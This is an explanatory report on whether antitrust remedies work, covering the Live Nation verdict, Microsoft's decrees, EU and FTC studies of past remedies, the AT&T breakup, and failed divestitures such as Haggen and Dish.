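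The jury also found an average overcharge of $1.72 per ticket. According to WTOP News, the figure applies to 22 states. Antitrust law triples it to $5.16, but total damages depend on how many tickets count. Live Nation says the finding covers only 257 venues over five years and puts damages below $150 million before tripling, according to CelebrityAccess' *Live Nation Remedies Trial Could Run Into 2027* (2026). Tripled, that would be less than $450 million.

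AEG presents the verdict as confirmation that both decrees failed. The jury did reject Live Nation's claim that it faces healthy competition, after 15 years of orders meant to preserve competition. But the jury was deciding antitrust claims, and a company can obey every term of a decree and still hold an illegal monopoly through conduct the decree does not mention. The verdict is therefore better evidence that the decrees were too narrow than that Live Nation breached them.

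Judge Arun Subramanian must still decide whether the DOJ's deal is in the public interest under the Tunney Act, which governs federal antitrust settlements. In October, Live Nation disclosed that it had been in contact with the White House before the settlement, including a February call between President Trump and the company's chief executive. The states have urged the judge to examine those contacts and to reject or modify the deal.

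Live Nation has asked the judge to set the verdict aside, arguing that the states proved no economic harm to venues and that emotion swayed the jury (Houghton, 2026, *Live Nations Demands Judge Overturn Monopoly Jury Verdict*). The two sides were still arguing over the request in early November (Atkins, 2026, *Live Nation Cites 2nd Circ. Eyewear Ruling In Fighting Verdict*).

As of November 24, 2026, the judge had not ruled on either matter. If the verdict stands, a trial without a jury will decide the remedy, in February 2027 at the earliest. The states want Ticketmaster separated from Live Nation and amphitheaters sold. They also propose a conduct rule banning long exclusive contracts. Live Nation predicts that the outcome after any appeals will not differ much from its deal with the DOJ.

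### Microsoft's late documentation

Microsoft's American decree decayed more slowly. The DOJ and a group of states sued the company in 1998 for protecting its Windows monopoly against software such as the Netscape browser and Sun's Java. Programs written for these products could in principle run on any operating system, which would have made Windows easier to replace. The trial judge ordered a breakup, but an appeals court set that order aside in 2001, partly because of doubts about causation. In November 2002, Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly entered a five-year behavioral decree.

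The decree barred Microsoft from punishing computer makers that installed competing software. It let computer makers and users hide the icons of some Microsoft programs, such as its browser, and required Microsoft to disclose the programming interfaces those programs used. Three experts formed a technical committee to help enforce the decree.

The decree also required Microsoft to license its protocols to makers of competing servers, the machines that store files and manage printers and passwords for an office. Protocols are the detailed rules for the format and order of messages between a Windows computer and a server. If only Microsoft knew these rules, only its servers could work fully with Windows.

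To use a license, a competitor needs an accurate written description of each protocol. Microsoft's protocols existed mainly as working code, and the documents it produced had many gaps and errors. The technical committee kept finding faults, and in 2006 Microsoft began to rewrite the documentation. By then, more than three of the decree's five years had passed, and one of its main requirements still wasn't working as intended.

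Microsoft agreed in 2006 to extend the protocol provisions for two years, to November 2009. In January 2008, at the request of a group of states and over the company's objection, Judge Kollar-Kotelly extended most of the remaining provisions to the same date. She reasoned that the parts of the decree were meant to operate together but had never done so because of the delay, and she said the extension was not a punishment. A further extension by agreement kept the decree in force until May 12, 2011. The DOJ later cited her 2008 ruling on a court's power to modify a decree when it asked to change Live Nation's.

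The extensions replaced the lost time but could not restore the market conditions of 2002. Netscape's owner had ended support for its browser in 2008, and Oracle had bought Sun. Firefox, which grew out of Netscape's code, and Google's Chrome had taken much of the browser market. Internet Explorer's share had dropped from over 90% to around half, though estimates varied. Apple and Google were building large businesses on phones, where Windows was weak.

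The decree can be read as a failure. It was meant to reopen competition with Windows, yet Windows still ran about nine in ten personal computers when the decree ended. Neither Netscape nor Java had become the threat Microsoft feared, and useful protocol documentation came only after many customers had chosen their servers.

The other reading is that the decree protected later competitors. Microsoft could not threaten computer makers that installed Firefox or made Google their default search engine, so new browsers and web services could reach users through Windows without Microsoft's permission. In 2007, for example, Microsoft agreed to let users and computer makers choose a different default desktop search program after Google complained that the one built into Windows Vista put Google's product at a disadvantage. The DOJ took this view in 2011, crediting the decree with helping to make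 markets such as browsers more competitive.

The second reading fits the timing of Firefox and Chrome, but it depends on what Microsoft would have done without the decree. The lawsuit alone may have made Microsoft's managers cautious. Google also had the money and popularity to resist pressure that had hurt Netscape. The decree probably helped new products that reached their users through Windows but did little to weaken Windows.

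### The missing browser screen

In Europe, Microsoft breached a much simpler duty. In December 2009 the European Commission settled its objections to the bundling of Internet Explorer with Windows by accepting a binding commitment from Microsoft. For five years, Microsoft would show European users whose default browser was Internet Explorer a screen for choosing another. Anyone with an affected computer could check compliance by seeing whether the screen appeared.

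From May 2011 until July 2012, the screen did not appear on computers with Service Pack 1, a major Windows 7 update. According to the Commission, about 15 million users did not see it. Microsoft said its engineers had failed to update the code that determined which computers should receive the screen.

The Commission had relied on Microsoft to report on its own compliance. In December 2011, when the screen had already been missing for months, Microsoft reported that it was complying. The Commission learned of the lapse only after outsiders told it that some computers were not showing the screen. It then told Microsoft, which investigated and confirmed the fault.

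In March 2013 the Commission fined Microsoft €561 million for failing to show users the browser choice screen it had promised. This was the Commission's first fine for breaking a commitment of this kind, and it treated Microsoft's cooperation as a mitigating factor. The Commission did not have to prove that Microsoft removed the screen on purpose. The missing screen kept users on Internet Explorer, so Microsoft had less commercial reason to notice this mistake than one that cost it customers. An outside trustee could have found it within days by checking a few ordinary computers.

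Microsoft had to keep performing this duty and could fail to do so with each new version of Windows. The commitment also quickly became less relevant. By the time it expired in December 2014, Chrome had overtaken Internet Explorer in Europe, and people were doing more of their browsing on phones, where the screen had never applied.

### Orders that never made the news

These cases are well documented because something went wrong. The DOJ described Live Nation's conduct in detail because it wanted to change the decree, and the Commission investigated the browser screen because it had disappeared. When a company obeys an order for ten years, nobody has a reason to file such papers, so these three prominent cases can show how orders decay but not how often.

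A violation also does not prove that an order had no effect. Live Nation may have threatened fewer venues, or threatened them less openly, than it would have without the ban. The Ticketmaster president who warned Venue C of a "nuclear" response reportedly added that he would deny saying it, which suggests that the ban had at least made such threats risky. The ban may also have encouraged some venues to choose a competitor despite the pressure, though nobody can observe how many would have done so without it.

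The missing browser screen is closer to a test, because the remedy stopped and then restarted. Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, estimated that it lost six to nine million downloads because of the lapse. Mozilla had an interest in a high figure, and some people who download a browser never use it. But if the estimate is even roughly right, the screen sent users to a competitor while Microsoft displayed it.

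## What do systematic studies of past remedies find?

To learn how often remedies fail, a researcher has to start with a list of orders and find out what happened to each. According to Simmons & Simmons' *EC study advocates for faster and more efficient EU antitrust remedies* (2025), the European Commission had no such evaluation of its antitrust remedies until it commissioned one from outside experts, which it published on February 20, 2025.

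### Twenty years of European decisions

*Ex post evaluation of the implementation and effectiveness of EU antitrust remedies* (Sciaudone, Neri and colleagues, 2025) examined the Commission's non-cartel antitrust decisions from 2003 to 2022. The team came from the law firm Grimaldi Alliance and the economic consultancy NERA, and included Thomas Hoehn, who works as a monitoring trustee. Several members described the study's design and results for Wolters Kluwer.

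Of the 108 decisions, 57 found an infringement under Article 7 and 51 made a firm's own commitments binding under Article 9. About 80 percent of the Article 7 decisions only ordered the firm to stop and, in later years, not to do anything equivalent. The other 12 went further, but only one imposed a structural remedy. Firms offered purely structural commitments in six of the Article 9 cases, which brings the total to seven structural remedies among the 63 decisions that NERA counts as remedies decisions.

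The researchers then evaluated 12 cases in depth. They left out decisions that the courts had annulled or were still reviewing, including three against Google, and took the five most important of the remaining Article 7 cases. They ranked the Article 9 cases by an index that included each decision's length and number of downloads, then picked seven from the top of the list while keeping a mix of periods, concerns and remedies. They relied mainly on interviews with Commission staff, the firms and other companies in the market.

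The researchers asked whether the firm in each case had implemented the remedy, meaning it did what the decision required, and whether the remedy was effective, meaning it achieved the decision's intended objective. Firms had fully implemented three quarters of the remedies, but fewer than half of all the remedies were fully effective. If each case counts once, about nine of the 12 remedies were fully implemented and at most five were fully effective. The researchers could not reach a firm conclusion on one case, about the chipmaker Broadcom, whose obligations were still in force.

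Wolters Kluwer's *Fixing the fix?* found that purely behavioral remedies did worst on both implementation and effectiveness, with two thirds of them partly or completely ineffective. Firms always implemented the structural remedies, which were generally effective. Remedies that combined the two types fell in between.

### How a firm can comply without restoring competition

Suppose a court orders the pipeline company to delete an exclusivity clause from its contracts and the company does so, but the only competing pipeline closed two years earlier for lack of customers. The company has fully implemented the remedy, but the remedy has achieved nothing because the refiners, though now free to switch, have no other pipeline to use.

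Moss (2018), in *Realigning Merger Remedies with the Goals of Antitrust*, compares remedies to regulatory standards. In her view, a structural remedy is closer to a performance standard, which sets a goal that the firm must reach. A conduct remedy works like a design standard, which a firm satisfies by following the listed requirements, so the risk that those requirements are wrong falls mainly on consumers.

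Delay can make a remedy's requirements the wrong ones. In one of the 12 European cases, the Commission suspected a patent holder of misleading industry bodies into adopting standards that relied on its patents, so that it could charge excessive royalties. The Commission obtained a cap on the royalties, but by then the market had adapted to the company's pricing, and prices fell less than expected. Article 7 proceedings took about 45 months on average and Article 9 proceedings about 26, so the Commission often acts on a market that has already changed.

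Other cases went wrong at the first stage. One company had to share technical documentation with rival developers, but for years the documentation it supplied was incomplete and unusable, much as happened under Microsoft's American decree. Another company formally complied, but the researchers could not establish how far or to what effect. The Commission had appointed no trustee, and all the key market participants declined to say whether the commitments had made any difference.

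Sciaudone and colleagues recommend removing the rule in Article 7 that ranks behavioral remedies ahead of structural ones. The Commission would choose whichever remedy is effective and proportionate in each case, the standard EU law already sets for national competition authorities. They also suggest that in complex cases the Commission should decide on the infringement first and the remedy later, and consult market participants on a proposed remedy before imposing it.

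The case for this change rests more on the weakness of behavioral remedies than on evidence that structural ones have worked under Article 7. The Commission imposed only one structural remedy under that article in two decades, and the firm had cooperated. Nearly all the European evidence on structural remedies comes from firms that volunteered to sell something. Still, if behavioral remedies fall short as often as the 12 cases suggest, a rule that makes them the default is hard to defend. If Maier-Rigaud and Loertscher are right that Article 7 already puts effectiveness first, the change would be expected to clarify the law more than alter it.

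### American divestitures before and after 1976

A sale can also go through as ordered without improving competition. Davidson and Licker (1999) stress in *A Study of the Commission's Divestiture Process* that selling the assets is not enough, because the buyer has to be able to replace the competition the merger removed. They wrote the report for the FTC's staff, which had interviewed the buyers of divested businesses.

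The economists Kenneth Elzinga, in 1969, and Robert Rogowsky, in 1982, each found that most of the older American divestitures they studied had failed. In those days the agencies often learned of a merger only after it had happened, and on average the sale came more than five years later. By then the merged firm might have shut down a redundant glass furnace, which becomes inoperable once it cools, or dismissed employees whose knowledge nobody had written down.

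Congress responded with the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976, which requires firms to notify the agencies before merging. The agencies could now insist on a remedy before the firms combined their staff and equipment.

| Orders studied | Test of success | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 39 orders on mergers before 1960 (Elzinga) | An independent competitor, established in good time | 4 succeeded |
| 104 orders from 1969 to 1980 (Rogowsky) | His own ranking of each order | Fewer than 20 percent succeeded |
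| 37 divestitures under orders from 1990 to 1994 (Davidson and Licker) | The buyer operates viably in the market | 28 succeeded (76 percent) |
| 50 orders from 2006 to 2012 (FTC, 2017) | The remedy maintained or restored competition | Slightly more than 80 percent succeeded |

The tests differ, so the percentages are not strictly comparable. But the gap between the second and third rows is probably too large for the change of test alone to explain. All four rows mostly or entirely concern divestiture, and the main change was when the sale took place.

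One breakup that plaintiffs now seek, separating Ticketmaster from Live Nation, would come more than 15 years after the merger. The case therefore resembles those in Elzinga's sample more than it resembles a modern merger settlement. How close the resemblance is depends on how far the company has combined the two businesses.

### The FTC's two studies

The 1999 study covered 35 orders, under which the FTC had approved 50 buyers. The staff interviewed 37 of these buyers, eight of the firms that had to sell, and two third parties. They counted a divestiture as successful if the buyer could start operating fairly quickly and compete in the market. They did not fully analyze whether competition had returned to its earlier level.

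A buyer's survival is a weak test of a divestiture, since the buyer may remain a minor competitor while prices stay high. A buyer can also be satisfied with a divestiture that did little for competition. One buyer was running its new business profitably but not independently of the seller, and the staff counted that as a failure.

The success rate is also uncertain because the staff did not interview 13 of the buyers. One declined, and the staff could not arrange interviews with the others. If all 13 had failed, the success rate would drop from 76 percent to 56 percent, and if all had succeeded, it would rise to 82 percent. Companies that have left a market are probably harder to reach, so the true figure may be somewhat below 76 percent.

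But buying a business is risky even without a court order. Davidson and Licker cite research in which acquiring firms regarded about a third of ordinary private acquisitions as failures, and another study in which buyers later sold off more than half. Some of the nine failed divestitures might have failed however well the FTC had designed them.

The study's most useful comparison is between sales of ongoing businesses and sales of selected assets. An ongoing business comes with customers, staff and a plant, so its buyer can start selling the next day. A package of selected assets might include only a patent, a brand name or some equipment, and the buyer must supply the rest. Buyers of ongoing businesses succeeded in 19 of 22 cases, and buyers of selected assets in 9 of 15. If the kind of package made no difference, a gap at least this large in favor of ongoing businesses would still occur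 by chance about 7 or 8 times in 100.

Nineteen of the 37 buyers still depended on the seller after the sale, for example for supplies or technical help. This dependence prevented six from competing effectively and harmed another seven, but it was critical to the success of the remaining six. The conduct duties inside a structural remedy can therefore decide whether it works. The figures do not prove that such ties cause failure, though, because buyers of incomplete packages are the most likely to need help.

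The FTC's second study, released in 2017, covered all 89 of its merger orders from 2006 to 2012. The staff examined 50 of them as case studies and asked whether the remedy had maintained or restored competition, a stricter test than in 1999. They interviewed other market participants as well as the buyers, and required significant competitors to hand over seven years of sales data.

All the divestitures of ongoing businesses passed this test, compared with about 70 percent of the selected-asset packages. The gap was in the same direction in 1999, so it is less likely that either result was due to chance. The few remedies for vertical mergers, which were largely behavioral, also achieved their goals.

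For the other 39 orders, the staff mostly checked whether the divested business or product was still on the market. Of 43 businesses divested under 15 orders on supermarkets, clinics, funeral homes and similar local services, 39 were still in the market, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Paul Weiss Discusses an FTC Study on Merger Remedies* (2017). In the 24 pharmaceutical orders, 75 percent of the 60 divested drugs that were already on sale stayed on the market. Companies also withdraw drugs that were never under a divestiture order, so the remedy cannot be blamed for all of the remaining 25 percent.

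The success of the vertical remedies is the best evidence for conduct orders in either FTC study, but it comes from only a few orders, all of them the FTC's own. Moss notes that in the same period the DOJ settled several prominent vertical mergers largely with conduct remedies, including Comcast–NBCU and Ticketmaster–Live Nation. With so few orders, adding those two could change the study's result.

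### Kwoka's price comparison

Prices are a more direct test of a remedy than the survival of a buyer. For his 2015 book *Mergers, Merger Control, and Remedies*, John Kwoka, who co-wrote the case against conduct orders with Moss, collected published studies that estimated how prices changed after 49 mergers, joint ventures and similar arrangements between competitors. He grouped the cases by what the authorities had done about each one and averaged the price changes in each group.

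Prices rose by an average of 7.05 percent after mergers approved with a divestiture and 16.03 percent after mergers approved with conduct conditions. Kwoka concluded in his book that neither type of remedy had been especially effective and that conduct remedies were "by far the weaker of the two." Supporters of stricter enforcement cited the book as evidence that American agencies had been too tolerant, according to Truth on the Market's *FTC Economists' Paper Discredits Claims of Inappropriately "Weak" Merger Enforcement* (2017), a commentary that sides with the book's critics.

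Those critics, the FTC economists Vita and Osinski, objected in *John Kwoka's Mergers, Merger Control, and Remedies* that some of the cases dated from the 1970s and that other bodies, such as the Transportation Department, had handled several of them. Their main objections were statistical. The divestiture average came from six cases and the conduct average from four. Vita (2018) restated these statistical objections in *Kwoka's Mergers, Merger Control, and Remedies*.

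Kwoka had also given each estimate the same weight, regardless of its precision. The usual method gives precise estimates more weight by dividing each one by the square of its standard error, a measure of its likely error. Suppose one study finds a price rise of 20 percent with a standard error of 10 points, and another finds a rise of 2 percent with a standard error of 1 point. The simple average is 11 percent, while the weighted average is about 2.2 percent. Kwoka had not reported standard errors for his averages, so a reader cannot tell whether the gap between 7 and 16 percent is larger than chance would produce.

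Kwoka replied in a 2017 paper with the same main title as the book, *Mergers, Merger Control, and Remedies*. According to Vita, who quotes and summarizes his arguments, Kwoka defended using older cases and said his critics had ignored evidence elsewhere in the book. He considered the weighting method infeasible for studies of this kind, partly because a single study often reports several estimates for the same merger. He also conceded that three cases did not belong in the sample, because the underlying studies had not tested the remedy's effect. Removing one of them, the merger of Xidex and Kalvar, lowered the divestiture average to 5.6 percent, which he said was still well above the zero that a fully effective remedy would produce.

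Vita replied that economists routinely use the weighting method and that the textbook Kwoka relied on recommends it. On the evidence elsewhere, he pointed out that Kwoka himself had said the book's studies of groups of mergers could not be matched to particular remedies.

Vita is right that the sample is too small to show that conduct remedies are weaker than divestitures. Removing a single case changed the divestiture average by about a fifth, and four conduct cases would average 16 percent if prices rose by 7 percent in three of them and 43 percent in the fourth. The averages don't show that conduct remedies work either, and Vita and Osinski had their own interest as FTC officials defending their agency's record.

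Kwoka's comparison also covers only mergers between competitors. Conduct remedies have the most support in vertical mergers, and American authorities have accepted them mainly in those cases. His result therefore does not contradict the FTC's finding that its few vertical remedies succeeded.

### Hard cases and easy ones

Agencies choose remedies to fit the case, so the success rates of two remedies may differ because the remedies were used in different kinds of cases. Suppose an agency has 100 easy cases and 100 hard ones. Either divestiture or a conduct order would work in 90 percent of the easy cases and 40 percent of the hard ones. The agency uses divestiture in 80 of the easy cases and 20 of the hard ones, and conduct orders in the rest. Divestiture then succeeds in 80 of 100 cases and conduct orders in 50 of 100. A study comparing these rates would find a gap of 30 percentage points,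 even though the two remedies work equally well in each kind of case.

Real agencies may sort cases this way when they turn to conduct orders because they can't find a clean way to divide a business. But the opposite can also happen. In Europe, the ranking in Article 7 should lead to divestiture in some of the harder cases, and the raw numbers would then understate how well structural remedies work.

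The European comparison has other, similar problems. All six structural commitments under Article 9 concerned energy markets, so comparing structural with behavioral remedies there partly means comparing energy with other industries. The Commission also had trustees in all six of those cases but in only about half of the purely behavioral ones, so weaker supervision may explain some of the behavioral commitments' poor results. The researchers recommend making trustees standard. One of them works as a trustee, but the pattern in the data independently supports the proposal.

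Studies of remedies leave out mergers that the authorities blocked or that firms abandoned. Moss argues that these cases have become more common because the agencies could not find an effective remedy for some large mergers. An agency that blocks its hardest cases will have a higher success rate in the rest, whichever remedy it uses. Changes in this practice could account for part of the improvement between 1999 and 2017.

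### Who does the grading

In both of the FTC's studies, the agency's own staff designed the remedies, chose the test of success and judged the results. Hughes Hubbard's *FTC Issues Report Confirming the Effectiveness of Its Own Merger Remedies* (2017) makes this point in its title and points out that nearly 20 percent of the case-study orders failed. The FTC did publish those failures, and its 1999 report describes problems with its earlier orders, including sellers that proposed weak buyers or obstructed the buyers.

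The European study had outside authors, but the Commission paid for it, and much of the evidence came from people with a stake in the findings. Case teams had designed the remedies, the firms had promised to obey them, and competitors might hope for stricter ones. Asking all three groups helps offset these biases because their interests conflict.

Even better interviews would not show what would have happened without the remedy. If prices rise by 7 percent after a merger with a divestiture, they might have risen by 15 percent without the divestiture, or the increase might reflect higher raw material costs. The European study acknowledges a similar difficulty. If competition looks healthy after a remedy, the remedy may have worked, or the original conduct may have done little harm. In Article 7 cases, the firm also receives a plain order to stop, and researchers cannot easily separate the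 effect of that order from that of any further duties.

### One grade per remedy

These studies give each remedy a single grade and do not track its effect from year to year, so they cannot show whether conduct orders typically weaken over time.

Suppose an equal-terms order prevents 90 percent of the harm from the pipeline company's discrimination in its first year, 80 percent in its second, and so on down to 10 percent in its ninth. Another order prevents 50 percent every year. The two have the same average effect over nine years, but a researcher who studies them in the second year will judge the first order better, and one who studies them in the eighth year will judge it worse.

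The FTC's survival figures have the same limitation. Four of the 43 local businesses had left the market by the time the staff checked. If all four closed within months of the sale, the FTC had probably chosen weak buyers or incomplete packages, but if they closed one at a time over several years, the remedy was losing its effect.

European researchers found that problems of implementation and effectiveness were concentrated in the earlier cases, and they infer that the Commission has become better at designing remedies. But the older remedies have also had more time to go wrong, so if conduct orders decay, the same pattern would appear even if the Commission had learned nothing. Researchers could separate the two explanations by comparing old and new remedies at the same age, for example five years after each decision.

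The FTC came closest to having the necessary data. With seven years of competitors' sales figures, an economist can plot a divested business's market share over time and compare it with shares before the merger. For conduct orders, the equivalent might be an annual record of how long rivals wait for service and how long the firm's own business waits. Sciaudone and colleagues recommend that the Commission start to collect and analyze market data at set intervals after a decision. To detect every kind of decay, the Commission would have to keep doing this after the order expires, when the firm no longer has any duty to report.

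## Do breakups and divestitures enforce themselves?

Breakups have a reputation for being self-enforcing, meaning that they keep working without anyone measuring compliance. The reasoning, as the economist Lawrence White described it in *Structural Remedies In Antitrust* (June 2026), is that once a market has its new structure, neither the prosecutors nor the court should need to keep watching the defendant. White adds that practice is more complicated, because the divested assets, whether a plant, a brand or a patent, have to create the conditions for stronger competition in their new owner's hands.

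*Revisiting Structural Remedies* (Kwoka, 2024) is more skeptical. Like Pittman, Kwoka accepts that a separate firm's pursuit of profit can replace oversight if the divestiture is done correctly. But the merging firms help design and carry out the sale, and they don't want it to succeed. Kwoka writes that they have at times sabotaged divestitures that looked straightforward. In both accounts, a sale can enforce itself only if the buyer has what it needs to compete and does not rely on the seller for it.

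The seller usually finds the buyer, and Wolters (2026) argues in *Courting Chaos in Market Competition* that the seller is tempted to choose a weak one. Suppose two refining companies merge and must sell a refinery. A strong buyer offers $100 million, but competition from it would reduce the merged company's profits by $8 million a year. A weak buyer offers $80 million and would reduce them by only $2 million a year. Selling to the weak buyer saves the company $6 million a year, which makes up for the lower price in a little over three years, so the company prefers that buyer. Wolters would make merging firms disclose every bid to the FTC, which in this example could then ask why the company had turned down the higher one.

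In *Fix It or Forget It*, Kwoka and the law professor Spencer Weber Waller propose relieving the agencies of the problem entirely. An agency would accept only limited divestitures that the firms have made, or committed to, before they file their merger. The heads of the DOJ's Antitrust Division and the FTC moved in this direction in the early 2020s, preferring to block mergers rather than negotiate. That policy has since softened, and in May 2026 the leaders of both agencies said they were open to settlements, according to Skadden's *Beyond Divestitures* (2026).

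### What the AT&T breakup did by itself

Before 1984, AT&T sold long-distance calls and owned most of America's local telephone companies. Competing long-distance carriers such as MCI needed the local companies' lines to reach customers. Kauper (2009), who headed the Antitrust Division in 1974, recalls in *The AT&T Case* that he filed the government's suit that year partly because AT&T refused to connect such carriers. Officials at the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had told the Justice Department that AT&T was "unregulatable".

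The settlement, *Modification of Final Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 1982), required AT&T to give up its local companies. First it had to transfer enough staff, equipment and technical information for them to operate independently. It also had to end the contracts that tied them to Western Electric, AT&T's manufacturing arm. AT&T then distributed the local companies' stock to its shareholders. The breakup took effect on January 1, 1984, and placed the 22 operating companies (Congressional Research Service, 1984) under seven regional holding companies.

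From the day of the breakup, a regional company earned nothing extra when a customer chose AT&T over MCI for long-distance calls. At first the same people owned shares in both AT&T and the regional companies, an arrangement the Supreme Court had distrusted in the du Pont case. But the companies had separate managers responsible for separate profits, and the overlap would shrink as shareholders traded.

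Other parts of the decree needed someone to enforce them. Even a local company with no motive to discriminate might be slow to rebuild exchanges designed around AT&T. The decree therefore imposed an equal-access duty, and the regional companies had to submit compliance procedures to the DOJ.

| Part of the AT&T decree | What made it work | Supervision |
|---|---|---|
| Separate ownership of the local companies | Each company's interest in its own profits | None of day-to-day motives |
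| Priority support from AT&T for the local companies | A duty that AT&T had no commercial reason to perform well | Until September 1987 |
| Equal access for long-distance carriers | Published tariffs and DOJ review, helped by the change of motive | Continuing |
| Limits on the regional companies' other businesses | Court rulings on each exception | Continuing, with no fixed end |
| Ban on AT&T's buying back a local company | The visibility of a purchase | Occasional |

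### Twelve years of exceptions

The limits on which other businesses the regional companies could enter took up most of the court's time. The decree barred them from long-distance service, information services, telephone equipment manufacturing and almost any other business that was not a regulated monopoly. A regional company that sold long-distance calls would have had AT&T's old motive while controlling the same local lines, so the breakup could enforce itself only if the regional companies stayed out of that business.

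The bans had no end date, but a company could escape one by showing there was "no substantial possibility" that it could use its monopoly to impede competition in the new market. Each request needed the approval of both the DOJ and the court (Rubin and Dezhbakhsh, 1995, *Costs of delay and rent‐seeking under the modification of final judgment*).

Requests arrived almost immediately. Judge Harold Greene ruled on thirteen in a single 1984 decision. The Senate record on govinfo includes a 1995 complaint that the average time pending had grown from five months for early requests to two and a half years. The Department of Justice told the court in 1996 that it had completed forty reviews the previous year, many of them complex. The backlog had stayed the same because the companies had filed more new requests in 1995 than in the previous three years combined.

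Some disputes were very detailed. In 1992, Judge Silberman and two colleagues decided an appeal about whether the regional companies could centralize signaling, the exchange of messages that sets up a long-distance call. Even the simple ban on buying back local companies needed interpretation. When AT&T wanted to buy the mobile operator McCaw, Greene (1994), in *United States v. Western Electric Co*, had to consider whether the purchase would break the ban, because McCaw held minority stakes in mobile systems that regional companies controlled.

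Relaxing a structural limit can create new conduct duties, as *United States v. Western Elec. Co., Inc* (Greene, 1995) shows. The regional companies asked for permission to sell long-distance service to their mobile customers. Greene found that they still controlled a link that most of these calls had to use, though competitors had begun to offer an alternative in some areas. He allowed the companies to sell the service only where at least one such competitor operated and was legally free to provide the link.

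He also attached conditions that required the companies to sell long-distance service through separate subsidiaries and obtain DOJ approval for an equal-access plan. They could only resell capacity bought from other carriers, with no more than 45 percent from any one of them, so each company needed at least three suppliers. To favor one carrier's network, a regional company would have had to collude with that carrier while still buying most of its capacity from others.

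But Greene rejected the DOJ's proposal for a further order against discrimination. He wrote that "to enjoin discrimination is not adequate, as a practical matter, to prevent it", and that another injunction would give the court one more order to enforce.

Estimates of how long the breakup took depend on whether these years count. PYMNTS's *AT&T* (2026) summarizes a paper that describes the breakup as completed in two years with few adverse effects. Fox and Baker call it a rare success that took a decade to implement. Two years fits the transfer of ownership, while a decade is closer to the time the court spent supervising what the new companies could do.

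Kauper believes the breakup achieved most of what he had hoped, but calls Judge Greene's regulatory role inappropriate and ineffective. He concedes that Greene may have had little choice, because nobody else was carrying out a policy for the industry. Kramer (2022) concludes in *A Lesson From the Landmark AT&T Breakup* that the breakup needed a specialist regulator as well as antitrust enforcers. The two views are compatible, since a regulator could have done the work that Kauper thought unsuitable for a judge. Someone would still have had to do that work as long as the regional companies kept their local monopolies and wanted to enter other markets.

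### The Bell companies recombine

Congress replaced the decree with the Telecommunications Act of 1996, which substituted duties that officials had to define and measure for a ban on owning both local and long-distance businesses. A regional company could now offer long-distance service in its own territory once the FCC judged that it had opened its local network to competitors, according to a description of the Act held by the University of New Hampshire. The Department of Justice says this meant connecting competitors' networks to its own, leasing them parts of its network at rates based on cost, and selling them its retail services at a wholesale discount.

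The old companies then recombined. Bell Atlantic bought Nynex, another regional company, became Verizon and later bought MCI. According to a court opinion available from the Department of Justice (2007), SBC, also a regional company, agreed in 2005 to buy AT&T for about $16 billion. SBC then took AT&T's name. The 1982 decree had barred AT&T from buying a local company, but the decree was no longer in force, and here the local company was the buyer. In 2006 the renamed AT&T agreed to pay $67 billion for BellSouth.

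In *The AT&T/BellSouth Merger*, Winston and Crandall (2006) describe the merger as a big step toward reassembling the old AT&T but no threat to competition. Kauper, who supported the breakup, rejects the claim that the mergers made the breakup futile, because the new companies faced far more competition than AT&T did in 1974. The old ownership structure had largely returned, but customers now had alternatives such as mobile phones.

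Critics doubt that the AT&T breakup was needed to produce the results credited to it. Crandall (2003) titled his work on breakups *Costly Exercises in Futility*. A critic of the decree claims, in slides available from the Department of Justice, that long-distance prices fell faster in Canada and the EU, which had no such decree. The critic attributes most of the American decline to FCC-ordered cuts in charges for using local networks. Kauper says he does not know whether a duty to connect competitors, together with the sale of some equipment businesses, would have been enough. The AT&T case is therefore better evidence that separation can remove a motive than that separation was the only way to open the market.

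The AT&T breakup may also have been unusually easy to carry out. AT&T already ran its local service through separate companies, agreed to the breakup, and drew up most of the reorganization plan itself. Kauper thinks such circumstances are unlikely to recur.

### Buyers that could not replace a competitor

AT&T's local companies had customers and networks from their first day as independent firms. Many merger divestitures instead depend on the buyer becoming a stronger competitor than it has ever been. Kwoka cites three American examples in which the buyer failed to do so.

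When the supermarket chains Albertsons and Safeway merged in 2015, the FTC required them to sell 168 stores, and Haggen bought 146. Haggen ran 18 stores in Washington and Oregon before the deal and grew to about nine times as many within months. Of its new stores, 83 were in California, where it had no experience, customers or established suppliers. Haggen filed for bankruptcy in September 2015, less than eight months after the FTC announced the settlement.

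Haggen sued Albertsons for more than $1 billion, alleging that Albertsons had supplied misleading price data, which led Haggen to charge too much, and had left some stores with the wrong stock. Albertsons denied the claims and the companies settled, so no court decided whether sabotage or Haggen's own inexperience did more damage. Both explanations involve the transfer, when the buyer was weakest and needed the seller's information. Albertsons later bought back dozens of stores.

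Advantage, a low-price car rental brand, still depended on its former owner after it was sold. Hertz agreed to sell it in 2012 to win approval for buying Dollar Thrifty, a competitor larger than Advantage. Franchise Services of North America, a much smaller company that mainly franchised rental offices, bought it. Advantage continued to lease its cars from Hertz, so one of its largest competitors supplied its most important asset and profited from the lease. Advantage filed for bankruptcy in November 2013, within a year of the sale. Another investor bought most of the business, but Hertz and Avis took over some of its airport locations.

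T-Mobile and Sprint were two of the four national mobile networks in the United States. The DOJ allowed them to merge in 2020 on the condition that Dish, a satellite television company, would become the new fourth. Dish bought Boost, a prepaid mobile brand with about nine million customers. It began as a customer of T-Mobile, whose network it could use for seven years while it built its own.

The two companies were soon in dispute over Sprint's older network, which many Boost customers' phones still needed. T-Mobile planned to shut it down earlier than Dish said it had expected. The DOJ expressed concern, and T-Mobile postponed the shutdown by three months, to March 2022. Boost had lost about two million customers by the end of 2024.

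Dish did build a network, but it was expensive, attracted few users and left its parent company, EchoStar, heavily in debt. In 2025 the FCC began examining whether EchoStar was meeting its obligations to use its spectrum, the radio frequencies that a mobile network needs. EchoStar agreed to sell spectrum licenses to AT&T for about $23 billion that August and others to SpaceX for about $17 billion in September. The remedy had been intended to preserve four networks, but Dish gave up building the fourth, and Boost would continue as a brand that relied mainly on the network of AT&T, one of the other three.

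T-Mobile's conduct is probably not the only cause of this outcome. A new network needs billions of dollars before it has many customers, and pressure from the FCC gave EchoStar another reason to sell. But the DOJ's remedy depended on overcoming these weaknesses in the buyer's position.

Most remedies in the FTC's 2017 study did better. Kwoka and Valletti, replying to critics of the Live Nation suit, also point to many successful breakups. But the three failures show that a sale does not enforce itself when the buyer cannot pay its bills or needs its main competitor's help to stay in business, because the buyer's profit motive then cannot restore competition.

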